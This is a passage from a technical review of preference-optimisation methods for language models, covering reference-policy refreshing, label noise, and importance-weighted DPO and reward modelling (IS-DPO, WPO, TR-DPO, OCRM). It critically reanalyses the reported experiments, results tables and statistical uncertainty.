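The cycles may partly reflect how the tables were built. A judge who compares A with B on correctness and B with C on verbosity can easily produce a cycle, so the experiments do not show how common cycles are in ordinary preference data. They also give little support to the idea that on-policy data cause collapse, because more on-policy sampling slightly raised the final entropy in the runs that varied $\lambda$ separately. With DPO, unlike with IPO, $\alpha$ had little effect on the strength of the oscillations.

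### Why a fixed anchor can also fail

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that keeping the reference policy fixed can also fail badly, at least when training on rewards. Their example has one prompt and a starting model that writes the best response at least one time in six. Training follows the exact gradient of the reward minus a KL penalty towards the starting model. The penalty must be weak for the policy to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. The policy can then first move towards responses that are good but not the best, and the probability of the best one falls to about $e^{-c/\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$ for some constant $c$, even though the average reward keeps rising. The gradient then almost vanishes, and recovery takes exponentially many steps.

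Refreshing the reference policy allows a strong penalty in every round without limiting the final result. If each round reaches its optimum exactly, the shortfall in reward after $T$ rounds is at most $\beta \log C / T$, where $1/C$ is the starting model's probability of a best response in this one-prompt problem. With $C = 6$ and $\beta = 1$, about 180 rounds bring the policy within 0.01 of the maximum, and the best response becomes more likely in every round. Huang and colleagues show that small errors are tolerable because, if every round ends close enough to its target, the policies keep at least half of the starting model's probability of a best response on most prompts.

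This is consistent with the rule that $T$ rounds at $\beta$ equal one round at $\beta/T$, because the rule compares exact solutions, while the theorem about the fixed anchor concerns the path that gradient steps take to reach one. If the anchor also generated the latest data, a strong penalty also limits the importance weights. For a simplified class of policies, Huang and colleagues bound the weight of a response by a constant, although at their recommended setting that constant is $e^8$, or about 3,000. They add that the anchor is useful even when every gradient step uses new responses and so needs no importance weights.

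An experiment by Zhang and Zhang is consistent with this. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.6% on five mathematics benchmarks with a moving anchor and 33.0% with a fixed one. However, the moving anchor was replaced every 160 updates over 8,000 updates, which makes 50 rounds. In the exact theory, this also makes the penalty for moving away from the starting model 50 times weaker, so the comparison can't show whether the higher score came from a better training path or from the weaker penalty.

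### Label noise that outlasts its round

Fu and Xue raise a further objection to refreshing the reference policy. If wrong labels have distorted the current policy and it becomes the new reference, the loss then penalises departures from the distorted policy, and later rounds may amplify the error.

In the two-response example, suppose the judge reverses every label in the third of ten rounds. With a full anchor refresh and new labels each time, that round subtracts 0.2 from the log-odds instead of adding it. The final log-odds are 1.6 instead of 2, and the better response ends with probability 0.83 instead of 0.88. No later round removes the error. With a fixed anchor, the error disappears once the policy has trained on the next batch, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it halves every round.

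But the refreshed anchor also carries forward what the policy learned from correct labels. If the errors in different rounds are independent, the signal grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the noise only with its square root. Repeated errors are worse because they also grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A judge who slightly overrates long answers might add 0.05 to their log-odds each round, which raises the probability of the longer of two equally good answers from 0.51 after one round to 0.62 after ten. When the anchor is refreshed on stored data, every mislabelled pair causes this problem, because the same wrong label counts again in each round.

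Fu and Xue tested three rounds of DPO with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using new responses and a new anchor in each round. They reversed a share of the labels at random and measured how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before preference training:

| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, merged anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
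| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

The merged anchor is a weighted average of the parameters of the models from all rounds so far, with weights learned from preference data. At 10% and 30% noise, ordinary iterative DPO got worse in the third round, as the objection predicts. But every round had its own reversed labels, so the new noise, not the inherited anchor, may be the cause. At 70% noise, most labels are reversed, so training on them should produce the steady decline that occurred. The merged anchor also helped when no labels were reversed, so protection from noise cannot be its only advantage.

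*ADPO* (2025) tested refreshing in a small experiment with noisy preferences and a small network choosing among four candidates. An anchor refreshed every five epochs beat a fixed one in three of four scenarios, by 5 to 11%. This would make sense if the noise in those scenarios mostly averaged out while what the policy had learned accumulated.

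## Training experiments that reweight fixed preference data

Reweighting is meant to give stored data some of the advantage that fresh data have in training. In experiments from 2024 that Nguyen and colleagues summarise, online and offline preference training both over-optimised, but online training got better results for a given KL divergence, and offline training lost more quality after its peak. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the difference.

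Fresh data is not always better. *WPO* applied its weighted loss to responses from different models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-Instruct did better with its own responses than with other models' responses. Mistral 7B did slightly worse with its own, which the paper attributes to their lower quality. Both models did best on a mixture of their own responses and GPT-4-turbo's. Response quality therefore explains part of the gap, and reweighting cannot add good responses that the dataset lacks. If the paper's explanation is right, today's stronger models should gain more from their own responses than the models of 2024 did.

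### Weighted DPO on summaries

Nguyen and colleagues tested the pair weight most directly with IS-DPO, their weighted DPO loss. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on summaries of Reddit posts and on the chosen responses from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH). They used the resulting model both as the reference policy and in the denominator of the weights.

The main experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as the judge. This model agreed with 75.2% of held-out preference labels. Win rates measure how often it scored the trained policy's summaries above the dataset's chosen summaries. Each method trained for two passes through the data at $\beta$ = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, with three random seeds. For the final comparison, each policy generated two summaries for each of 512 held-out posts.

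The experiments compared IS-DPO with ordinary DPO and three methods meant to limit over-optimisation, namely $\chi$PO, DPO with a length penalty, and regularised preference optimisation (RPO), which adds the ordinary imitation loss. At $\beta = 0.01$, every method except $\chi$PO and IS-DPO over-optimised, with win rates that peaked after 30–40% of the data and then fell while the KL divergence kept growing. IS-DPO's win rate kept rising or stayed flat, and the square root of its KL divergence settled at about 5.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, IS-DPO moved further from the reference policy than the other methods and scored higher.

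An error in the appendix complicates the figure of 5.5. The KL estimator printed there has one of its ratios inverted. If the code had the same error, the reported value of about 30 nats would be the sum of the KL and chi-squared divergences, and the KL divergence could be at most about 3.3 nats. The stored data would then cover the policy's responses far better than a divergence of 30 nats implies.

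### The cap on the weights

Nguyen and colleagues limit the pair weight to avoid exploding gradients. Their text describes a cap, but the printed formula is $\max(W, \epsilon)$, which is a floor. With $\epsilon = 2.7$, the formula would raise a weight of 0.00012 to 2.7 and leave a weight of 1,000 unchanged. The abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 version also describes clipping to a maximum value, so the intended formula is almost certainly $\min(W, \epsilon)$. The reported behaviour also fits a cap, because a floor would keep every pair's weight from approaching zero.

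In the experiment that varied the cap, the best setting was $\log \epsilon = 1$, a cap of about 2.7 if the logarithm is natural. It gave a win rate of about 92% and the largest KL divergence. Higher caps generally allowed larger updates and better win rates, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that a few pairs would dominate training if the cap were very high.

With a cap of 2.7, a pair can count at most 2.7 times as much as in ordinary DPO, but it can count a thousand times less. The method can therefore remove the influence of pairs that the current policy would no longer generate, but it can barely increase the influence of pairs that have become common. This is the truncation bias described earlier, with a rather strict cap.

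### Dialogue and instruction following

Nguyen and colleagues trained one set of models on HH for dialogue and another on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of instructions and responses, for general instructions. They trained both sets for one pass at $\beta = 0.05$. They compared the HH models' responses with the dataset's chosen responses, and tested the UltraFeedback models on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's response to GPT-4-turbo's, and MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10.

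| Method | HH win rate, reward model (%) | HH win rate, GPT judge (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 ± 0.5 | 71.1 ± 0.6 | 5.81 | 5.39 |
| RPO | 81.5 ± 0.4 | 66.5 ± 0.4 | 5.77 | 5.29 |
| DPO with length penalty | 83.9 ± 0.8 | 58.0 ± 1.0 | 3.71 | 5.24 |
| $\chi$PO | 81.3 ± 1.5 | 67.2 ± 1.4 | 6.85 | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6 ± 0.6 | 74.0 ± 0.9 | 6.33 | 5.44 |

The gain of 2.9 points on HH with the GPT judge is the clearest result outside summarisation. It is large compared with the ± values, which are standard deviations over three seeds. But the GPT judge was used on only 256 prompts, so the choice of prompts adds a standard error of about 2.8 points to each win rate. Some of this error cancels when methods are compared, if they all answered the same prompts. The length penalty came second with the reward model as judge but last with the GPT judge.

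The benchmark results give little evidence about the effect of the weights. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, so a win rate near 6% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is larger than the difference between DPO and IS-DPO. The two methods differ by 0.05 on MT-Bench, while *WPO* reports that GPT-4's average score for the same outputs can vary by up to 0.1 between runs. Nguyen and colleagues used the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so their scores are not comparable with those in other papers. They did not test larger models because of the cost.

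### Better estimation or automatic stopping

IS-DPO could outperform DPO because its weights estimate the on-policy loss, or because they stop training before quality falls. Nguyen and colleagues compare the falling weights to early stopping, which suggests the second explanation.

The weights can fall quickly because DPO may make both responses in a pair less likely. If the log-probability of each response falls by 2 nats on average, a typical pair weight is $e^{-4}$, or about 0.02.

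The point where the divergence settles may depend on the optimiser as well as the weights. Nguyen and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so if all weights fell slowly by the same factor, most of the effect on step size would cancel. The updates shrink if the weights fall faster than the running average adjusts, or if the gradients become so small that a constant in AdamW's denominator dominates. The learning rate also declined on a fixed schedule, which helps every method level off near the end.

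Importance-sampling calculations support the stopping explanation for the later part of training. For 100,000 stored pairs, the threshold of Chatterjee and Diaconis corresponds to a divergence of about 5.8 nats per response, or a root KL of 2.4. If 5.5 is a true root KL, then for much of training the policy has diverged too far for 100,000 pairs to estimate the on-policy loss, even if the importance weights use the right denominator.

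Two results are harder to explain by stopping alone. At $\beta = 0.1$, IS-DPO moved further than its competitors and still outperformed them. Within the tested range of caps, performance generally improved as truncation became milder and the estimator came closer to the exact one. Both results are consistent with some benefit from weighting pairs differently. However, a higher cap also allowed more movement, so the cap comparison changes the stopping point as well as the weighting.

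A cleaner test would give every pair in a batch the batch's average weight, which would keep the fading but remove the reweighting between pairs. Nguyen and colleagues do not include this test. Their experiments give good evidence that IS-DPO prevents over-optimisation on TL;DR, but much weaker evidence that it does so by estimating the on-policy loss.

### WPO: weights without a denominator

*WPO*, from researchers at Zoom, derives its weights from a hypothetical sampling procedure. The current policy generates pairs of responses, and the developer keeps a pair only if the stored dataset already contains a label for it. Over infinitely many draws, how often each stored pair appears is proportional to $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, so the method weights the DPO loss by this product and detaches the weight from the gradient.

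This reasoning is correct for a fixed list of stored pairs, because the weights give the current policy's distribution restricted to that list. But as Ackermann and colleagues pointed out, the generating policy determined which pairs entered the list, and the weights don't correct for this unless that policy was uniform.

The method departs further from importance sampling in practice. Products of hundreds of token probabilities are tiny and vary enormously, so *WPO* takes their geometric mean. It then divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at the same position:

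$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right).$$

The paper calls this step weight alignment. It is meant to give responses from the current policy a weight near 1 whether the prompt has one obvious answer or many possible ones. Suppose every token is a choice between two options, each with probability 0.5. The average probability of a sampled token, which is the new denominator, is then 0.5, so every response has a weight of exactly 1. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.82, and a long response from the policy has a weight of about 0.88. Without alignment, the two weights would be 0.50 and 0.72. The new denominator is computed from the current policy, so it still contains no information about who wrote the data.

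The experiments used 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs, written by models such as GPT-4 and Llama-2. In a second, mixed setting, the starting model wrote five candidate responses to each prompt, GPT-4-turbo wrote a sixth, and GPT-4-turbo scored them all. The table gives win rates against GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, with standard deviations over five seeds:

| Model and data | DPO (%) | WPO (%) |
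|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 20.6 ± 0.7 | 24.4 ± 1.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, UltraFeedback | 28.2 ± 0.5 | 33.8 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral 7B, mixed | 37.9 ± 1.2 | 42.0 ± 1.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, mixed | 44.2 ± 1.2 | 45.8 ± 1.3 |

On UltraFeedback, WPO's gains over DPO are several times larger than the differences expected from random seeds alone. WPO also beat DPO in direct comparisons on MT-Bench questions, about 60% of the time with Mistral and 58% with Llama. The 76.7% win rate in the abstract came from a different model, Gemma-2-9b-it, and the description of that run includes no DPO result for comparison.

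Part of the gain came from aligning the weights. With Mistral on UltraFeedback, the geometric mean alone gave a win rate of 22.0%. Dividing by the most likely token's probability raised this to 23.0%, and the version in the formula reached 24.4%. The weights also raised the win rate with the IPO loss, from 25.0% to 29.4%.

If the weights worked by correcting the distribution of responses, they should help less when the model wrote most of the candidates itself. The gain shrank from 5.6 points to 1.6 with Llama, but with Mistral it was 3.8 points on UltraFeedback and 4.1 on the mixed data.

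In another test, weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as the full method, while weighting by the chosen response alone did worse than ordinary DPO in most settings. This is even harder to explain as a correction for off-policy data, because an on-policy pair needs two on-policy responses, so both weights should matter. *WPO* concludes that on-policy rejected responses matter more than on-policy chosen ones.

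A different mechanism could produce the same pattern. DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response, and doing this to an already unlikely token changes the logits a lot. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability, which is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9. Weighting by the rejected response reduces the influence of pairs whose rejected responses contain many unlikely tokens. This may protect the model from large, uninformative updates even if the weights don't estimate an on-policy average.

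### Weight ablations in reward-based training

Two methods that learn from rewards instead of pairs include runs with and without weights. Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, train on stored responses whose reward exceeds the reference model's estimated average for the prompt. Their method, A-LoL, multiplies each response's gradient by the amount of this excess and by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, clipped to between 0.1 and 1.9. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on HH with three seeds and scored its responses with a larger reward model:

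| A-LoL version | Average reward on HH |
|---|---|
| No weight | 56.4 ± 0.6 |
| Response weight | 57.3 ± 0.3 |
| Token weights | 57.6 ± 0.5 |
| KL penalty instead of a weight | 57.9 ± 0.3 |

The weights improved results by about a point, but a KL penalty did at least as well, so the benefit may come from keeping the policy near its starting point. However, the KL version could become unstable late in training. Without clipping, the weights fluctuated so much that the model degenerated completely. On Reddit replies, the response weight made almost no difference, while token weights raised the total reward from 3.15 to 3.28 with upvoted replies and from 3.13 to 3.18 with downvoted ones.

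The other method's weights are more likely to have the right denominator. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, train a policy together with a value network, which predicts the future reward from each point in a response. Their method, DQO, fits both by squared error. Such a fit converges to an average over the data, but the value network should learn the average over the current policy's responses, so old data give it the wrong target. DQO therefore multiplies both losses by a capped, detached response weight.

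Ji and colleagues tested the weights by training a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on 20 of its own answers to each mathematics problem. With weights on both the policy's loss and the value network's loss, the model solved 64.5% of the problems in GSM8K and 24.9% of those in MATH, a harder set. Without the weight on the policy's loss, it solved at most 58.7% and 22.0%. Removing only the value network's weight lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point on GSM8K and 2.6 on MATH. The differences are sizeable, but the paper reports variation only over repeated sampling from a trained model, not over repeated training runs. The rewards also come from checking answers, so the result does not show that the same weights would help a preference loss.

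### Weights that correct something else

Several methods with similar names use weights for other purposes. TIS-DPO (token-level importance sampling) estimates how much each token contributes to the reward by comparing the predictions of two contrasting language models. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei et al., 2026) uses token weights to reduce the effect of wrong labels. It lowers the weight at positions where the model finds the rejected response's token unusually likely compared with the chosen one's. The weights multiply the log-ratios inside the gap $h_\theta$, not the loss. With 30% of labels reversed, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model reached a gold reward of 3.82 with PORT and 2.66 with DPO, which is evidence of robustness to noise but not about off-policy estimation. *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift* (Lodkaew, Fang et al., 2025) does use importance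 weights, but to make the training data resemble deployment conditions. Its method, IW-DPO, allows the prompts, responses and labels all to change, whereas the pair weight changes only the policy that writes the responses.

### Who wrote the responses

Few of these experiments have the actual writer of the responses in the denominator:

| Method and data | Writer of the responses | Denominator | Did the denominator write the data? |
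|---|---|---|---|
| IS-DPO, TL;DR | Not stated | Fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B | Unknown |
| IS-DPO, HH | A 52-billion-parameter model | Fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B | No |
| IS-DPO, UltraFeedback | GPT-4, Llama-2 and others | Fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B | No |
| WPO, UltraFeedback | GPT-4, Llama-2 and others | None | – |
| WPO, mixed data | The starting model and GPT-4-turbo | None | – |
| A-LoL, HH | A 52-billion-parameter model | Fine-tuned LLaMA-7B | No |
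| A-LoL, Reddit | Reddit users | DialoGPT, a small dialogue model | No |
| DQO, GSM8K and MATH | Gemma, with modified sampling | Gemma, without the modifications | Nearly |

The derivation of IS-DPO assumes that the reference policy wrote both responses. This is false for HH and UltraFeedback, so the proof that the weighted loss is unbiased does not apply to those results. For TL;DR, Nguyen and colleagues do not say whether the gold model relabelled existing summaries or judged new ones from the reference policy. Baheti and colleagues use the reference model in place of the one that wrote the responses, and justify this by noting that they trained it to imitate the stored responses. But a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way does not assign the same probabilities as the much larger model that wrote them. Their method, A-LoL, also discards all rejected responses and about a third of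 the chosen ones, so the remaining data no longer follow any single policy's distribution.

With the wrong denominator, the weighted loss has a different target:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,f(y)\right] = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,f(y).$$

The sum takes responses from the actual writer's distribution and weights each one by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. When training begins, these two policies are equal, so every weight is 1, however different the writer was. Suppose the writer gives a short response probability 0.1, the reference policy gives it 0.001 and the current policy gives it 0.002. The correct weight is 0.002/0.1 = 0.02, because the current policy is 50 times less likely than the writer to produce this response. The computed weight is 0.002/0.001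 = 2, because the response has become twice as likely since training began.

On HH and UltraFeedback, IS-DPO measures drift from the starting model. It reduces the influence of pairs that have become less likely, which can still prevent over-optimisation. The HH result supports drift-dependent weighting as a training method but does not test off-policy estimation in the strict sense.

DQO comes closest to the correct weight, but its formula doesn't account for the sampling settings. Gemma generated its answers at temperature 0.9 from only the likeliest tokens, while the formula uses the model's unmodified probabilities. If these settings raised the probability of each chosen token by 5%, the computed weight of a 200-token answer would be about 17,000 times too large. Capping the weight hides this error without correcting it.

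For public datasets, a developer could fit a new model to all the stored responses, both chosen and rejected, and use its probabilities as the denominator of the weights. Small errors would still multiply across tokens. If the fitted probabilities are 1% too low at every token, the weight of a 200-token response is about 7 times too large, and the weight of a pair of such responses is more than 50 times too large. The model is harder to fit when the responses come from a mixture of unidentified writers, and text written by people has no recorded probabilities to check the fit against. Developers who generate their own responses can avoid the problem by storing each token's log-probability under the actual sampling settings.

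## Training experiments that refresh the reference policy

Some training experiments refresh only the reference policy and keep the stored preference pairs, while others also refresh the model that generates the responses.

### Moving the anchor while the pairs stay fixed

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, updated the anchor during DPO and IPO training. They call the DPO version TR-DPO, for "trust region", after optimisation methods that keep each step close to a recent solution. A hard update copies the current policy into the anchor after a fixed number of steps. A soft update blends the parameters of the two models:

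$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}.$$

The partial refresh that Chen and colleagues analysed always mixes in the starting model. A soft update instead mixes in the previous reference policy, so the starting model's influence fades for any $\alpha$ above 0. TR-DPO keeps its stored pairs throughout and uses no importance weights, so it tests only the effect of refreshing the reference policy and is not evidence about off-policy estimation.

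Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the expected benefit by the curvature of the loss. With $v = \sigma(-\beta h_\theta)$, the second derivative of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$\beta^2\, v(1-v)\,\nabla_\theta h_\theta\,(\nabla_\theta h_\theta)^\top - \beta\, v\,\nabla_\theta^2 h_\theta.$$

As the gap widens, $v$ approaches 0 and the loss becomes flat. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. They suggest that training cannot easily reverse this where the loss is flat, and that probability therefore keeps moving to responses outside the data. A refresh resets the gap to 0. For a pair with $\beta h_\theta = 5$, this raises $v$ from 0.007 to 0.5 and $v(1-v)$ from 0.007 to 0.25.

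This explanation is incomplete because the factor $v$ also multiplies the gradient, so a pair on the flat part of the loss barely changes the policy's probabilities. A refresh makes that pair's gradient 75 times larger but leaves its direction the same, because the anchor does not appear in $\nabla_\theta h_\theta$. The refresh also changes the balance between pairs. With a fixed anchor, the pairs that the policy has not yet learned dominate the update, while right after a refresh every pair has the same factor of 0.5. The curvature argument is weaker for IPO, because one term of its second derivative does not shrink as the gap approaches its target.

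Results on a toy problem were consistent with the hypothesis. A tiny recurrent network learned three action sequences by imitation and then trained for 200 epochs on a single preference pair. Across 100 random seeds, ordinary DPO and IPO moved some probability to the seven sequences outside the pair. With soft or hard updates to the reference policy, the probability of those sequences fell and that of the chosen sequence rose. The comparison did not include a fixed reference policy with a smaller $\beta$, so it cannot separate the effect of updating the reference policy from that of a weaker penalty.

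### Results on Pythia and Llama 3

For dialogue (HH) and summarisation (TL;DR), Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes at $\beta = 0.05$. They used soft updates with $\alpha = 0.6$ or hard updates every 512 steps. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with those of an ordinary DPO model on 500 test prompts. Ties make up the remainder:

| Model and update | HH wins (%) | HH losses (%) | TL;DR wins (%) | TL;DR losses (%) |
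|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B, soft | 42.4 | 32.4 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| 2.8B, hard | 39.8 | 36.8 | 47.4 | 42.0 |
| 6.9B, soft | 35.0 | 40.6 | 40.0 | 47.8 |
| 6.9B, hard | 39.6 | 37.4 | 49.4 | 41.0 |
| 12B, soft | 40.0 | 36.0 | 43.8 | 45.0 |
| 12B, hard | 39.4 | 34.2 | 42.0 | 45.6 |

The difference between wins and losses has a standard error of about 4 points, so most of these results are compatible with no effect. The 6.9-billion-parameter model with soft updates lost more often than it won on both tasks, and the largest model did so on TL;DR with either update. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the same tests with IPO and KTO, a loss function that treats each response separately as good or bad. Across all three loss functions, hard updates won more often than they lost in 15 of 18 comparisons, and soft updates did so in 10 of 18.

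The TL;DR results are also hard to reconcile with the stated training settings. With a batch size of 128 and one pass through 73,396 pairs, training lasts 573 steps. A hard update every 512 steps would then happen only once, 61 steps before the end, when the learning rate has fallen to 13% of its peak. Such a late update could hardly produce the 14-point margin that the 6.9-billion-parameter IPO model achieved. Gorbatovski and colleagues also list an interval of 1,024 steps for this dataset, which a 573-step run would never reach. The runs may therefore have been longer than the stated settings imply.

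The gains were larger for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The Base version started from a model fine-tuned on public conversations and trained on UltraFeedback pairs, which other models had written. The Instruct version trained on its own responses, with a small ranking model choosing the best and worst of eight. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, with $\alpha = 0.8$ for soft updates and an interval of 32 steps for hard ones:

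| Model and loss | AlpacaEval 2: fixed anchor | Soft | Hard | Arena-Hard: fixed anchor | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 20.2 |
| Base, IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 | 17.8 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Instruct, DPO | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 | 32.6 | 34.7 | 32.4 |
| Instruct, IPO | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 | 30.5 | 33.8 | 34.5 |

The Base model's gains on AlpacaEval 2 are at least about ten times the standard error. But Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-anchor figures from an earlier paper whose set-up they copied, instead of training those models themselves. They also chose $\alpha$ and the interval based on AlpacaEval 2 scores. These scores changed fairly smoothly as the settings varied, so lucky selection is unlikely to explain a gain of 9 points. Such selection may help explain why the gains are smaller on Arena-Hard, where the confidence intervals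 extend about 2 points either way.

For the Instruct model with DPO, the win rate without length control rose by 9 points, but the length-controlled rate rose by only about 3, so much of the raw gain probably came from longer answers. The improvement seems specific to open-ended chat. On MixEval, a mixture of knowledge and reasoning tests, the Base model averaged 71.2% with ordinary DPO and 71.1% and 71.3% with the two reference-policy updates.

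### A weaker penalty or a better path

In the exact theory, repeated anchor refreshes have the same effect as a weaker penalty, so TR-DPO needs a comparison with DPO at smaller values of $\beta$. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much a smaller $\beta$ alone can achieve with a fixed anchor. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, again with length control:

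| $\beta$ | Mistral 7B (%) | Tulu 2 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | Degenerate output |

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the best value of $\beta$ added only 2.2 points for Mistral and 1.1 for Tulu over the common setting of 0.1. A hard update every 32 steps gives Llama 3 Base about 14 refreshes in one pass through UltraFeedback, which in the exact theory weakens the penalty by a factor of 15. Llama 3 Base gained 9.5 points with these updates, far more than Liu and colleagues obtained by weakening the penalty directly, but the models and training settings differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

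Gorbatovski and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH with fixed and moving anchors at several values of $\beta$. They measured each policy's KL divergence from the starting model and had GPT-4 score its responses to 150 provocative prompts on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. The two anchors gave similar scores at small divergences, but at larger ones scores fell sooner with the fixed anchor, and the moving anchor reached a higher peak.

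In one matched comparison, TR-DPO at $\beta = 0.03$ ended about as far from the starting model as ordinary DPO at $\beta = 0.01$. This fits the theoretical rule well, because hard updates every 512 steps divide the 1,256-step pass through HH into three rounds, and three rounds at 0.03 should equal one at 0.01. The rule does not explain why TR-DPO's responses were better at the same divergence. TR-DPO also gave higher probabilities to both the chosen and rejected responses in the data, so less probability had moved to responses that no judge had seen. This supports the idea that the path of training matters as well as the model's final distance from the start, but the evidence comes from one small model.

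*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller benefits. The method weights each preference pair by how certain an automatic analysis is about the reasoning in its two responses. These weights do not correct for which model wrote the pair, so they are not importance weights. The method can use either a frozen reference policy or one that keeps 99.5% of its old parameters at each step and so trails the current policy by about 200 steps. On mathematics, question answering, reasoning, summarisation and dialogue, Abas and colleagues describe the moving reference's gains in stability and calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy) as modest but consistent.

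### Reweighting a reward model between stages

The KL penalty in PPO also has an anchor. Ackermann and colleagues move it during training and use importance weights to retrain the reward model. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), works as follows:

1. The starting model writes about 278,000 pairs of responses, and a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labels them.
2. A smaller reward model trains on these pairs.
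3. PPO trains the policy against this reward model for 100,000 generated responses, with a KL penalty towards the policy from the start of the stage.
4. A new reward model trains on the original pairs, now multiplied by flattened pair weights for the current policy.
5. PPO continues with the new reward model and the current policy as the new anchor. The value network and the optimiser's stored averages start afresh.

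Steps 4 and 5 can be repeated without new labels. The denominator of the weights is correct because the pairs were sampled at temperature 1 from the starting model, which also provides their probabilities.

Reweighting matters because a small reward model cannot be accurate everywhere. It fits best where the training responses are common, and the weights can move that region towards the current policy. Weights would be unnecessary if the model could represent the gold model exactly and had enough data covering every response. Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a reward network that has only four hidden units and actions that are points in a two-dimensional plane. As the policy moved, the reward network became less accurate and ordinary PPO stalled. Retraining with exact, unflattened weights restored the accuracy near the current policy, and after three rounds the policy was close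 to optimal.

For language models, they measured how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's response to the dataset's reference response. The first column reports means and standard deviations over three seeds, and the others come from single runs:

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | Chat, Pythia 1B | Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
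| DPO | 43.7 ± 0.7 | 76.1 | 64.8 | 70.3 | 12.4 | 67.6 |
| WPO | 47.0 ± 2.2 | 77.1 | 64.5 | 71.5 | 10.9 | 64.5 |
| PPO (GRPO for 6.9B) | 62.9 ± 2.7 | 80.5 | 47.3 | 64.9 | 21.3 | 66.1 |
| OCRM, two stages | 71.4 ± 2.9 | 87.7 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 25.3 | 68.5 |
| OCRM, three stages | 73.6 ± 1.7 | 89.6 | 75.4 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |

The gain over PPO is large on TL;DR and small on chat. It does not depend on a particular gold model. When GPT-4.1 nano was both labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with three stages. The whole procedure took 19% longer than PPO.

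### How much the weights contribute

OCRM changes several things at once, so Ackermann and colleagues tested some of them separately. They used Pythia 1B on TL;DR with one seed:

| Version | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6 |
| PPO with a fresh value network and optimiser | 60.0 |
| PPO with a new anchor | 67.5 |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6 |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7 |

Updating the anchor alone raised the win rate by 7.9 points, while the complete two-stage method raised it by 9.0. How much the rest of the method adds depends on how many times the anchor-only run updated the anchor. If it did so once, it should be compared with the two-stage method, a difference of 1.1 points; if twice, with the three-stage method, a difference of 4.2 points. In the main experiment, win rates varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points, although part of that variation came from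 different starting models. With variation of that size, a single run is not enough to establish a 1-point difference, and a 4-point difference is not decisive either.

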